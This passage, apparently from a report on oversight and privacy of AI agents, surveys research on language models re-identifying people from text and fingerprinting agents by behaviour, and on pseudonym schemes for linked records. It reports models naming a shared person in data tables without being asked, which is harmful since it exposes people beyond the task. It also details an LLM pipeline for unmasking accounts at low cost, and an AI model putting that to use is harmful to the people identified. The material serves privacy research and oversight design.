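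The size of an anonymity set can overstate the protection it gives when one owner has several of the agents in it. If five agents' records look the same but all five agents belong to the foundry's owner, an attacker who finds the group has found the owner. Overseers who want to know how well their records protect people therefore have to count the owners in each set rather than the agents. If each agent has its own code, only someone who knows which agents share an owner can do this.

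## Experiments in which language models identify people from text

Language models (AI systems that read and write text) can now do much of the work of linking a coded record to a name if the record contains ordinary prose. They pick out revealing details, search the web for people who match them, and judge which person fits best. In 2026, several research teams measured how often this succeeds.

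### A test with a known answer

Researchers who try to identify truly anonymous people usually can't tell whether they have succeeded, and success could harm someone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by starting with people who had not hidden their names. These were 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles.

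A language model summarised each user's posts and removed anything that would lead straight to the person in a web search, such as the user's name, personal websites and account names. It replaced the name of any project the user had founded with a general description, but kept employers, places, interests and the names of colleagues. Another model, which could search the web, then tried to identify each person.

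Recall here is the share of all targets that the model named correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that were right. Lermen and colleagues ran the same test on two small groups from Reddit, a much larger discussion site:

| Whose posts | Targets | Right | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
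| Software engineers on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |

In nearly all remaining cases, the model gave no name. The engineers were probably harder to identify because many wrote about software in general and rarely mentioned their employers or projects.

### Matching accounts in bulk

Lermen and colleagues also built a method for matching two large collections of accounts. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and lists the details that might identify them.
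2. **Search.** Another model converts each list into a row of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. A computer then finds the candidates whose numbers are closest to the target's.
3. **Reason.** A language model reads this shortlist and picks the best match, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The method scores how plausible each match is, and the attacker discards those below a cut-off. A higher cut-off raises precision and lowers recall.

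In the main test, they looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the cut-off set for 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of them. An adaptation of the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on Netflix ratings found 0.1%, although it used 332 fixed attributes, such as employers and programming languages, instead of the ratings it was designed for. The search stage alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from a model reading the shortlist.

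The 45.1% represents 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones, so a few more wrong matches made with high confidence would change it considerably. A separate analysis in the same paper gives 33.0% for the same number of accounts and the same precision.

The method found far fewer people when the text contained less about them. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts between two imaginary accounts and kept only their opinions of films. At 99% precision, the method reconnected 2.8% of the pairs. At 90% precision, it reconnected 8.5% of all pairs and 48.1% of pairs with at least ten films in common.

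The researchers also split each user's general Reddit comments by date into two halves, a year apart. At 99% precision, the method still matched the halves for about a third of users. An owner's instructions to an agent might likewise make it possible to link the agent's files after its pseudonym changes.

### Interviews with scientists

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI system asked professionals how they use AI. The company had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, found 24 that mentioned published work, and used a language model to search for the publications.

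The model rated seven matches as very likely. Li checked them by hand and accepted six. In the seventh case, the model had found papers by many of the same people, but the scientist's project was probably still unpublished. Some of the six publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have only one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the choice to those authors.

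Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their model named 11. They rejected two of the names because those people's careers contradicted the interviews, and judged the other nine to be right. They estimate that they found 50% more people than Li but acknowledge that nobody can fully verify either result, since the interviewees' names are not public. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also identified six of the scientists. They can't tell whether these are the same six that Li found, because neither team published the names.

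Six of 24 and nine of 33 are both about a quarter, but the researchers had selected interviews that discussed past research. Six and nine are about 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 likely matches, or 3.4%. They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts. This rule removes lucky guesses but would not remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

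Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the publication of their interviews, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Overseers could not give the same answer if the law required services to keep agents' records, because the agents' owners would have had no choice.

### The cost of finding a name

In 2006, reporters had to read through Thelma Arnold's searches to identify her. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile in their web-search tests, and less than $2,000 in total. They say the models did in minutes what could take an investigator hours. The model correctly named two-thirds of the Hacker News users, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

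Li paid less than $0.50 per interview, and each took about four minutes, but most interviews revealed too little to identify anyone. Wen and Li found 43 matches in 1,250 interviews. At that rate and price, a match would cost up to about $15, not counting repeated attempts and the time spent checking the results.

Lermen and colleagues think the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would. The lower price makes more targets worth attacking. Nobody would have hired an investigator to find out who owned one coded file from a small foundry, but a thief with the files of 10,000 agents could have a model go through all of them for $10,000 to $40,000, then read only the ones it matched to names.

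### Whether the target is there to be found

In these matching tests, the right person was always among the candidates. Adding candidates lowered recall fairly modestly. At 90% precision, recall in the LinkedIn test fell from 68.3% with 1,000 Hacker News accounts to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate from this trend that recall would be about 45% with a million accounts.

Precision can fall much further if the target may be missing altogether. They give this formula:

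precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who are among the candidates. T is the share of present targets whom the attacker identifies correctly, and M is the share of present targets whom the attacker mistakes for someone else. F is the share of absent targets for whom the attacker names someone.

Suppose a thief has 10,000 coded agent files and a list of named businesses. If a file's owner is on the list, the thief's method picks the right name 50% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time. If the owner is not on the list, it still picks a name 1% of the time.

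| Owners who are on the list | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (100%) | 5,000 | 200 | 96% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 500 | 110 | 82% |
| 100 (1%) | 50 | 101 | 33% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 5 | 100 | 5% |

The thief uses the same method in every row, but in the last row, 20 of the 21 owners the thief names have nothing to do with the file.

An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most convincing matches. Lermen and colleagues report that, even if just one target in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their method would find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. This depends on a very small value of F, the rate of false matches for absent targets, which they estimated from 5,000 such targets. A single false match among the 5,000 would have reduced the precision to about 4%, so there must have been none at that cut-off. But even with no false matches in 5,000 attempts,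 the true rate could be as high as about 0.06%, and the precision would then be only 1.5%.

For linked agent records, π depends on where the attacker starts. If every agent has to register, a competitor looking for the foundry's file knows the records include it. A thief who starts with an unknown file and searches the web for its owner doesn't know whether the owner has ever appeared online.

### Whose text the researchers used

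People who link their accounts to their CVs probably reveal more in their posts than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that the recall they measured may therefore be higher than it would be for ordinary users. They argue that the rate of false matches should differ less, because a careful attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about other people.

A test on an anonymised dataset of web searches, created because of the EU's Digital Markets Act, had the same bias. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) explains that the testers tried to identify people with plenty of public information about them, such as lawyers, and that the risk to others may be lower. The testers also concluded that each success took too little effort to deter an attacker.

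This test had an advantage over the interview studies because Google's parent company, Alphabet, could check matches against the accounts behind the searches. But the company could not tell who had been using a shared computer. Overseers would have a similar problem if several employees gave instructions to one agent.

Wen and Li created a larger test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had answered questions from the public on Reddit under their own names, and had a language model write an imaginary interview for each, using facts from web pages the person had linked to. They then removed names and other direct identifiers and tried 15 combinations of models and settings, including models released several months after the ones Lermen and colleagues used. The best five combinations each identified 47% to 48% of the people. For each of the best six, 89% to 97% of the answers given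 with high confidence were correct.

The interviews contained facts from web pages that the models could usually find, so this test was easier than searching for an arbitrary person. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications appear together in public indexes, whereas many actors share the same film credits. A small foundry's trade and location might be enough to find it in a business directory, even without a list of publications.

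The models' main difficulty was finding a page about the right person, which even the best one did for only 53% of the interviews. When such a page appeared in the search results, the models gave the right name 91% of the time on average. Even a better model would therefore struggle to identify an owner who had left no public trace.

Three models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, using only what they had learned in training. This would matter less for the foundry's owner, whom few training texts are likely to mention. Anyone can download and run all three models, so a company that refuses to let its own model identify people cannot stop an attacker from using one of these.

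Newer models continue to improve at the related task of recognising who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that the model Fable 5.2 named the writers of 68% of scientific peer reviews, but only 31% of meta-reviews, which summarise other people's reviews. Overall, Fable 5.2 did considerably better than Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older.

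*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reported a weaker result on an easier task. The models narrowed five possible authors of a scientific text to about two, and these included the real author in slightly more than half of cases. Two names picked at random would include the real author 40% of the time.

### Removing clues from the text

The usual way to anonymise text is to run software that masks names, places and dates. Wen and Li tried this on 143 of their interviews, chosen from those that at least one model could identify. Average accuracy fell only from 75% to 62%, because a job description, a project and a time period can together identify someone without any names. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced accuracy to 34%, though some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcript errors.

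An instruction to protect privacy reduced accuracy further, to 22%, but an attacker would leave it out. Even with the instruction, the right name had already appeared in the model's search results in 37% of the cases where it gave no name.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, obtained better results by having a model look for the details that could identify a person and rewrite only those passages. They used 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which a model had previously found the interviewee or a small group that included them:

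| Treatment | Interviews still identifiable, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| Rewriting the revealing passages | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The ranges cover three attacking models, and the last column measures how many facts useful to researchers survived. Unlike differential privacy, which adds randomness to provide a mathematical guarantee, rewriting offers no such guarantee, and a stronger model might find clues that these three missed. Tianshi Li worked on both of these studies and wrote the original paper on the interviews, so they are not independent, but Lermen's and Ko's teams separately reached similar conclusions about the danger.

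The lost quarter of the information could be the part that matters most to an overseer. If the software changed "the generator is down from Wednesday" to "some equipment needed maintenance", the futures regulator could no longer tell that the notice came just before the sale.

### What carries over to agents' records

An AI agent's records can include its owner's instructions, the messages it sends, the text it types into other services, and events such as trades and furnace schedules. The experiments are most relevant to the instructions. The foundry's owner might write, "Move Tuesday's melt to the evening, because the harbour board wants its lock gates by Friday." A model could search for news about the lock gates and find out who was casting parts for them.

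Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, removed personal details from real messages that programmers had sent to AI coding agents and from ordinary conversations with chatbots. From the programmers' messages they also removed file paths, web addresses, account names and project names. They then compared each user's most recent messages with earlier ones whose authors they knew. Some users had no earlier messages in the collection, so the method also had to detect when there was no match.

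With the cut-off set so that the method wrongly accepted 10% of strangers, it correctly identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the programmers, but for at most about 10% of the chatbot users. This is partly because the method had only about 30 known programmers to choose from, compared with 500 to 1,500 known chatbot users. Programmers may also be easier to recognise because they return to the same project.

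Accepting 10% of strangers is a high error rate. If 100 of 1,000 anonymous users were known and 900 were strangers, the method would wrongly accept 90 strangers. It would correctly identify 50 to 75 programmers, or about 10 chatbot users. Its precision would therefore be at most 45% for programmers and 10% for chatbot users. Software that rewrote the messages to disguise their style and remove identifying details made almost no difference.

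The text that an agent types into other services resembles AOL's search logs. Ko and colleagues gave a model with web search the histories of 40 AOL users, chosen because the histories repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The model named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public sources, even though the researchers had excluded histories in which users openly identified themselves. They also gave it 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, and it correctly named one person. The researchers selected revealing material in both cases, so neither result shows how often a model could identify an ordinary user from their text.

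An agent usually writes its own messages, so they may lack its owner's personal style. This provides limited protection, because Lermen and colleagues' method relies mainly on what people say rather than how they say it. A polite, standardised email to the harbour board about its lock gates would still point to the foundry.

An attacker can't expect to find a name by typing a list of trades, meter readings or timestamps into a search engine, and needs another record of the same events, such as the broker's. Ko and colleagues tested whether an attacker could pick out Netflix users among 1,000 from a few of each user's ratings, with errors added. With eight ratings, Narayanan and Shmatikov's method found 98% of users and the model GPT-5 found 99%. With two, GPT-5 found 79%, the older method 56%, and another model, Claude 4.5, 53%. For numerical records, the main advantage of a language model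 may be that the attacker doesn't have to write a matching program.

A model can also identify someone in numerical records without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables that had exactly one person in common and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Depending on the type of data, Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the average to 7% or less for both models and slightly lowered the quality of their work.

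This could easily happen in an overseer's own office. An analyst might give an AI assistant the foundry agent's linked records and the public outage register and ask why the price of electricity futures rose. If the assistant's answer named the generator's owner, the analyst would learn this without approval from any court or registration office.

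## Experiments on recognising AI agents and their users

Observers can also recognise an AI agent by how it acts, even if its records contain no revealing text. They may learn which product it is (software that thousands of customers may use), that it is the same deployment as before (one customer's own configured copy), or who its principal is. The futures exchange might recognise the product behind the foundry agent's orders without knowing which customer's copy placed them, or recognise the same copy every week without knowing who owns it.

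### Recognising the product

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested seven agents that operate a web browser for their users, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use. They built a website that recorded how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, along with details of their browsers and computers. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum. For comparison, 56 students did each task three times.

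The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. Using behaviour alone, it achieved an F1 score of 0.999. This score combines precision and recall, and equals 1 when there are no errors. People moved the pointer continuously across the page, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to what they clicked. The agents also differed from one another. Some entered text one character at a time and others all at once, and some scrolled in short steps while others went directly to the part of the page they needed.

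The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score based on behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser and computer details raised this to between 0.93 and 0.97. However, the agents that ran locally used the same few test machines throughout, so the classifier may have improved partly by recognising the researchers' own computers.

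Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agents through seven web pages 30 times each, always with the same instructions. They also recorded 30 people and three conventional web crawlers (programs that follow links and copy pages). They trained a classifier on all but one run of each kind of visitor and tested whether it could identify the one left out, repeating this until every run had been tested.

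| Evidence | Accuracy for all visitors | Average F1 for the six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 86% | 0.84 |
| How the visitor sets up its encrypted connection | 77% | 0.58 |
| Information sent with each request | 82% | 0.66 |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 1.00 |
| All four together | 100% | 1.00 |

The first three accuracy figures include the crawlers, which are easy to spot, so the right-hand column is a better guide to how well the classifier recognises agents. The last two rows leave the crawlers out because they do not type or click. The agents based on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT set up their connections and requests almost identically, so the classifier often confused them on that evidence. It told them apart much better by the timing of their requests, with F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.95, and perfectly by what they did on the page.

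The perfect score comes from 210 visits to one website. Kang and colleagues did not test whether it would hold for later versions of the agents, and they expect accuracy to decline as the products change. They also acknowledge that two agents with identical software and decision-making would look like the same system.

Both classifiers chose from a list of products they had been trained on. An overseer would also meet unfamiliar products, which are harder to handle. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 language models that each controlled a browser through the same harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. The researchers left one model at a time out of the training data and checked whether the classifier flagged it as unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.6 for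 most models and 0.84 at best, but for one model it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks.

For known models, the paper's headline figure of 96% is the F1 score for the model that was easiest to recognise, on one set of tasks. The score for the hardest was 45%, on another set. Averaged over all models and tasks, the score was 27% after ten recorded events and about 75% for a complete session, compared with about 7% for random guesses. Much of the identifying information was in the timing of actions. Accuracy fell when the researchers disturbed the timing, but largely recovered after they retrained the classifier on similarly disturbed records.

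A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, even with the same models, so it had learned to recognise combinations of model and harness. If the company behind the foundry's agent replaced the model or the harness, an observer might have to learn to recognise the product again. This would not take long, because Lugoloobi and colleagues needed less than a third of their training records to get close to full accuracy.

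Websites can record mouse movements, but the futures regulator would normally receive only orders and trades. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) is closer to this situation because it uses logs of the steps that ten coding agents, built on models from four families, took to solve software problems. The sequence of actions was enough to identify the model with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 11.1% for random guesses. Placing orders and scheduling furnaces involve fewer kinds of action than programming, so a regulator would probably need longer records to reach the same accuracy.

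Recognising products would still help overseers. It could reveal that the same faulty trading agent was behind trades recorded under many customers' codes, which CAT's codes cannot show. It could also partly make up for missing IDs when a service does not ask agents for them. Wang and colleagues found that the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identified itself. In the outage register, behaviour could reveal that an agent had posted Wednesday's notice, and perhaps which product it was, but not which of the product's many customers it worked for.

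### Recognising the same deployment

None of these experiments tests whether an observer can recognise a particular customer's copy of an agent when it returns. Researchers would need to have many customers run the same product for weeks, and then try to match later records with earlier ones. In the browser experiments, the researchers ran every agent themselves and gave them all the same tasks. The coding study used public records of agents working on standard test problems. A classifier that always recognises Browser Use might be unable to distinguish the foundry's copy from anyone else's.

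*FP-Agent* contains some indirect evidence that websites could tell agents' owners apart. Details such as screen size and installed fonts mostly depended on the computer, and three different products gave identical details on the same Mac. An agent that runs on its owner's computer may therefore reveal the same details to every website it visits. The 56 students used their own computers and produced 57 different sets of details, which suggests that such details could distinguish many owners.

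An agent that runs on its provider's servers reveals less about its owner's equipment. Meta's Manus runs this way, and nearly 97% of its visits had the same set of details. Other customers' copies probably look much the same, so the foundry's owner might be harder to recognise when using a cloud agent than when using one installed in the office.

If the futures exchange and the outage register both logged these details, they could compare their logs to match an agent that used a different pseudonym at each. Under China's scheme, an agent shows every service the same public address, so they wouldn't need this comparison.

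The product and its owner's use of it may both change over time. ChatGPT Agent produced several sets of browser details during Wang's study, probably because OpenAI had changed the software. Such an update would make old and new records harder to match by the product's usual behaviour. A regulator could still match them by the size of the foundry's furnaces or the contracts it trades, which the update wouldn't change.

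An overseer may also want to know whether a deployment that has kept its code still uses the model on record. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a method for coding agents based on 272 measurements of how an agent checks its work, recovers from mistakes and uses commands, without using the names of the model or its provider. A similar test might reveal that a trusted model had been secretly replaced with a malicious one, which worried Ramil and colleagues. But the method compares agents' behaviour on a set of test tasks and needs separate reference data for each harness. A regulator would have to test the foundry agent directly, because its ordinary trading records would not contain those tasks.

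### From the agent to its principal

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues tried to learn about users from encrypted internet traffic. They imagined an eavesdropper on the user's wireless network or at their internet provider who can see the size, timing and direction of data packets but can't read them. An agent that searches the web and then writes a summary produces a different traffic pattern from one that draws a picture.

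One experiment used traffic from 50 popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT customised for particular jobs. A classifier identified the GPT from its traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. When the test also included traffic from 166 other GPTs, the score fell to 0.848.

They then tried to infer a person's occupation from the GPTs that person used. Someone who often consults a diagnostic agent, for example, may be a doctor. Zhang and colleagues tested this mainly on imaginary workers whose choices a language model generated, but they also surveyed 49 real people, who each chose and ranked five GPTs they would use at work. The researchers added errors to these answers to imitate the mistakes the traffic classifier would make, but did not record the participants' actual traffic.

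For the real people, the method's top three guesses, out of 11 broad categories, included the correct occupation 69% of the time. That is only slightly better than guessing the three most common categories for everyone, which would have been right 67% of the time because 33 of the 49 people were managers, technologists or clerical and service workers. However, an attacker might not know in advance which categories were the most common. The method's first guess is better evidence that it can infer occupation. It was right 46% of the time, while guessing "manager" for everyone would have been right 27% of the time.

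Correctly inferring a principal's category is far from enough to identify the principal. If 10 million principals were spread evenly over 11 categories, each category would still contain about 900,000 candidates.

A specialised product can reveal much more about its users. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rate what the use of each of 12,432 GPTs would reveal. By its ratings, 3,184 would point to a specific occupation and 110 to a specific health condition. These ratings are guesses about who would use each GPT, but the reasoning is plausible. If the foundry's agent were a product made for small metal foundries, recognising it would rule out nearly every other kind of business before anyone looked at a trade.

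Agents may also pick up habits from the people they work for. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared 10,659 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with their owners' posts on X. Across a wide range of features, the agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. The researchers suggest that owners may pass on their style through deliberate instructions or everyday use.

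This resemblance could help an attacker narrow the search, but it might be far too weak to identify the owner. Suppose an agent resembles its owner more than it resembles 80% of strangers. If the attacker ranked all 10,659 owners by resemblance to the agent, about 2,100 strangers would rank above the right person. The study measured the similarity between agents and owners who were already publicly linked, so it does not show how often someone could restore a missing link.

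People's own browsing can be much more distinctive. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and others on 150,000 people over two years, which found that browsing habits were highly individual and changed slowly. By combining these habits with browser details, the researchers identified people among 100,000 with an F1 score of 0.869. An agent's browsing might preserve some of this pattern because its owner still decides which tasks it does, but the agent may choose how to browse the web to complete them.

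No researchers appear to have tried to name an agent's principal from its linked records in several domains. The closest work may be Pham and colleagues' study of recognising programmers from their messages to coding agents, but they used only conversations with AI systems. A direct test would need volunteers whose agents trade, schedule equipment and post notices, as well as many other firms that the attacker could mistake for them. Until someone runs such a test, anyone estimating the risk to the foundry's owner has to combine results from different kinds of records.

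### What a new code would hide

Each field in the foundry's linked records may help to answer a different question:

| Logged field | Which product is it? | Is it the same deployment? | Who is the principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times | Pauses between actions reflect the model and harness | Trading hours and furnace shifts recur | The outage dates match a public notice |
| Counterparties | Little, unless the product works with only a few services | The same exchange and customers keep appearing | A broker or customer can supply the name |
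| Websites visited | The product may open pages in a typical order | The same suppliers' pages recur | An agent that edits the foundry's own website almost names it |
| Instructions | The product may add standard wording | Projects and phrases recur | Names, places and jobs give a language model something to search for |
| Amounts | The product may round orders in a particular way | Power use fits the same furnaces | The amounts match a broker's or power supplier's named records |

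Experiments support only some of these entries. Researchers have measured what timing reveals about a product and what text reveals about a person. The entries on counterparties and amounts are inferences from studies of people's contacts and purchases, and an agent's records might be more or less distinctive than a person's.

A new code would probably not hide the foundry agent from anyone with both its old and new records, because the agent would still trade the same regional futures and run the same furnaces. The new code would protect the owner from someone who had only a list of old codes, but not from an analyst who remembered the case.

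Recognising the product could be enough to connect an agent's old and new codes if few agents changed theirs at the same time. Suppose there are 10 million agents, 10,000 of which run the same product as the foundry's agent, and 200 agents, including the foundry's, get new codes on the same day. If the product is as common among the other agents changing codes as it is elsewhere, there is about an 82% chance that the foundry's agent is the only one of the 200 running it. In that case, an observer who knew which product the agent with the old code ran could pick out its new code. Without knowing the date of the change, the observer would have 10,000 candidates.

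Similar behaviour can also lead an overseer to link the wrong records. If a rival foundry in the same region used the same product, both agents might buy the same futures in the same minute and move melting to the same hours. An analyst who matched records by behaviour could then attribute the rival's trades to the foundry's owner. Before acting on such a match, the futures regulator should ask the registration office to confirm that both codes belong to the same agent.

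## Ways to reduce re-identification in linked records, and their cost to oversight

The foundry agent carried out its plan in five days, but a more patient manipulator could spread it over 90. Suppose the agent buys a few futures each week, gradually moves melting into the evening peak, then posts an outage notice and sells all the futures. Many safeguards protect owners by splitting or blurring long records, so they are especially likely to hide a slow plan like this.

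### Codes that change every week

If the agent gets a new code every week, 90 days of records are split into about 13 pieces, or 39 if each of the three domains uses its own codes. Each piece contains at most a few small purchases or a slight change in the furnace schedule. The five-day plan would still fit under one code if codes changed at weekends. Weekly changes therefore hide manipulation spread over many weeks better than manipulation completed within one, unless someone can link the pieces again.

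Engineers have designed a way to rejoin records held under different pseudonyms for cars. In vehicle-to-vehicle systems, each car broadcasts its position and speed up to ten times a second so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a collision. The car signs every message and attaches a certificate showing that the signature comes from a genuine car. Anyone with enough radio receivers could follow a car that always used the same certificate. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a design, supported by the US Department of Transportation, that gives each car at least 20 certificates a week to switch between.

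Several organisations share the work, so that none of them can follow a car alone:

- The registration authority knows which car has requested certificates but can't read the ones it passes on.
- The issuer makes the certificates but doesn't know which ones go to the same car, because the registration authority shuffles requests from many cars.
- Two linkage authorities each contribute to a number in the certificate called the linkage value.

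Each linkage authority starts with a random secret for the car, called a seed, and hashes it every week to get the next week's seed. From the current seed it computes a string of bits for each certificate. The issuer combines the two authorities' strings with XOR, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1010 and 0110 give 1100. The authority that supplied 0110 can't recognise the certificate from 1100, because it doesn't know the other string.

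When cars report that another car is sending false positions, a misbehaviour authority can ask the issuer and one linkage authority whether two certificates belong to the same car. The linkage authority can answer yes or no without revealing anything else. Banning the car takes more cooperation, because the issuer, the registration authority and both linkage authorities have to help the misbehaviour authority obtain the car's two current seeds, which it then publishes. Every other car can use the seeds to compute and reject the banned car's remaining certificates. Nobody can reverse a hash, so the published seeds don't expose the banned car's earlier trips.

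Overseers of AI agents would instead need to link an agent's earlier records. When the foundry agent sells on day 90, the futures regulator wants to know what it did on the previous 89 days, but that week's seeds would reveal only its later codes. The regulator could use the yes-or-no comparison on old records, but if 1,000 agents traded the contract each week, checking the seller's code against every code from the previous 12 weeks would take 12,000 comparisons. The linkage authorities could more simply give the regulator the seeds from the week when the suspected plan began, which would link only the agent's records from that week on. Those seeds would also reveal the agent's future codes, so the authorities would have to give it new seeds if the investigation cleared its owner.

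The separation works only if different organisations run the parts. An organisation that ran the issuer and either linkage authority could link every certificate in the system. Brecht and colleagues strongly recommend that the issuer and linkage authorities limit the number of requests they answer, log each one and have the logs audited regularly. They leave open what the linkage authorities should be allowed to reveal, and when.

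Giving an agent many valid codes at once, as the design does with cars' certificates, would be dangerous. A hacked car with 20 valid certificates could pretend to be 20 cars, and a trading agent with 20 valid codes could buy from itself while appearing to be many traders. Cars carry many certificates because they have little storage and are often offline. Agents are usually online, so an office could issue them one code at a time. The office could then also ban an agent by refusing it new codes. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (Yoshizawa et al., 2022) describes this as the European way of banning a car.

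### Following a car across a change of code

Tracking studies suggest that outsiders can often link records made under different pseudonyms without help from any authority. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) explains two ways. If only one of three nearby cars changes its pseudonym, a listener can match the old and new ones by elimination. Even if all three change at once, the listener can match them by predicting each car's next position from its messages.

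In *How well can your car be tracked*, Escher, Sontowski and colleagues simulated a day's traffic in Luxembourg, with about 214,000 cars changing pseudonyms as European guidelines recommend. A simulated eavesdropper monitored 200 junctions and tried to match cars that had changed pseudonyms between them. With only places and times, 12% of its matches were correct. The cars' messages also contain each car's length and width, and with these added, 71% of its matches were correct and it found 76% of the true matches. More traffic made the matches less reliable, because more cars of the same size were on the road together.

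The listener followed 83% of the cars it saw from first sighting to last, including about 84,000 that never changed code out of its sight. It followed about 71% of the cars that did change code out of its sight.

The size of its furnaces would identify the foundry, much as length and width identify a car. But such guesses are a poor substitute for authorised linkage. A regulator joining 13 weekly pieces would need 12 correct matches. If each match had an independent 71% chance of being right, the regulator would join all 13 pieces correctly less than 2% of the time. An attacker, however, might identify the owner from only two or three pieces.

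Codes that change at different times can also be linked to one another. Phones send out temporary identifiers for the mobile network, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and each changes on its own schedule. In *CrossLink*, Dutta, Dixit and colleagues (2026) show that a listener can use an identifier that hasn't changed to connect the old and new versions of one that has. In their simulation of a dense city, this method rebuilt the complete observed trail of 83% of users, compared with 22% for the best method that used one kind of signal.

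Domain-specific pseudonyms could fail in the same way. Suppose the foundry agent's futures code changes on Monday and its electricity code on Wednesday. Someone who can match trades with furnace schedules by their timing could tie both futures codes to the old electricity code, and so to each other. This matching is harder with agents than with phones, whose signals all come from the same place. Changing all the codes at the same moment would prevent the old electricity code from linking the two futures codes.

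Anything that stays the same when a pseudonym changes can link the old pseudonym to the new one. In *RADAR*, Gambigliani Zoccoli, Valgimigli and colleagues (2025) improved the tracking of cars between separate areas by adding the identifier of each car's Wi-Fi hotspot, which didn't change when the car's certificates did. A login or an internet address could link an agent's pseudonyms in the same way. They also note that the pseudonym-changing schemes that are hardest to defeat make cars stop transmitting for a while, which critics consider incompatible with road safety. For agents, the equivalent would be a gap in the records, which a manipulator could exploit.

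### k-anonymity

Overseers could make the records less specific instead of changing codes, so that several principals look alike. Sweeney's *K-Anonymity* (2002) defines a release as k-anonymous if each person in it is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. With k = 5, the foundry's entry might become "a metalworking firm in the north traded energy contracts in March", if at least four other firms had the same entry.

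The method works much better for short records than for long ones, because each added week leaves fewer principals with the same history. Keeping groups of five among 10 million principals over 13 weeks would require extreme blurring. If each week's record could take only three values, such as "used more power", "about the same" and "used less", there would be 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, possible histories, each shared by about six principals on average. With four values there would be 67 million possible histories, far more than the number of principals. Real firms keep similar habits from week to week, so the blurring would be less severe, but an overseer would still lose most of the detail.

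*Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019), a survey about records of people's movements, attributes much of the lost detail to a few points in each person's history that are especially hard to hide. The outage notice would be one such point in the foundry's records. The survey also describes a variant that preserves more detail by blurring only the points an attacker is likely to know. This might protect the owner from someone who knew only about the notice, but probably not from a broker, who knows every trade.

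Even rounding dates to the week would also hide the order of events in the five-day plan. Worse, k-anonymity requires blurring or deleting the most unusual records first, and a manipulator's records are likely to be among them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds randomness to the results of an analysis. Let D and D′ be two versions of the records that are identical except for one principal's entries. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

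Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.5, changing the foundry's entries can't make any result more than 1.65 times as likely. As *PCOR* (2021) points out, the guarantee holds even against an attacker who has auxiliary data, so it covers the kind of data used to re-identify Netflix subscribers.

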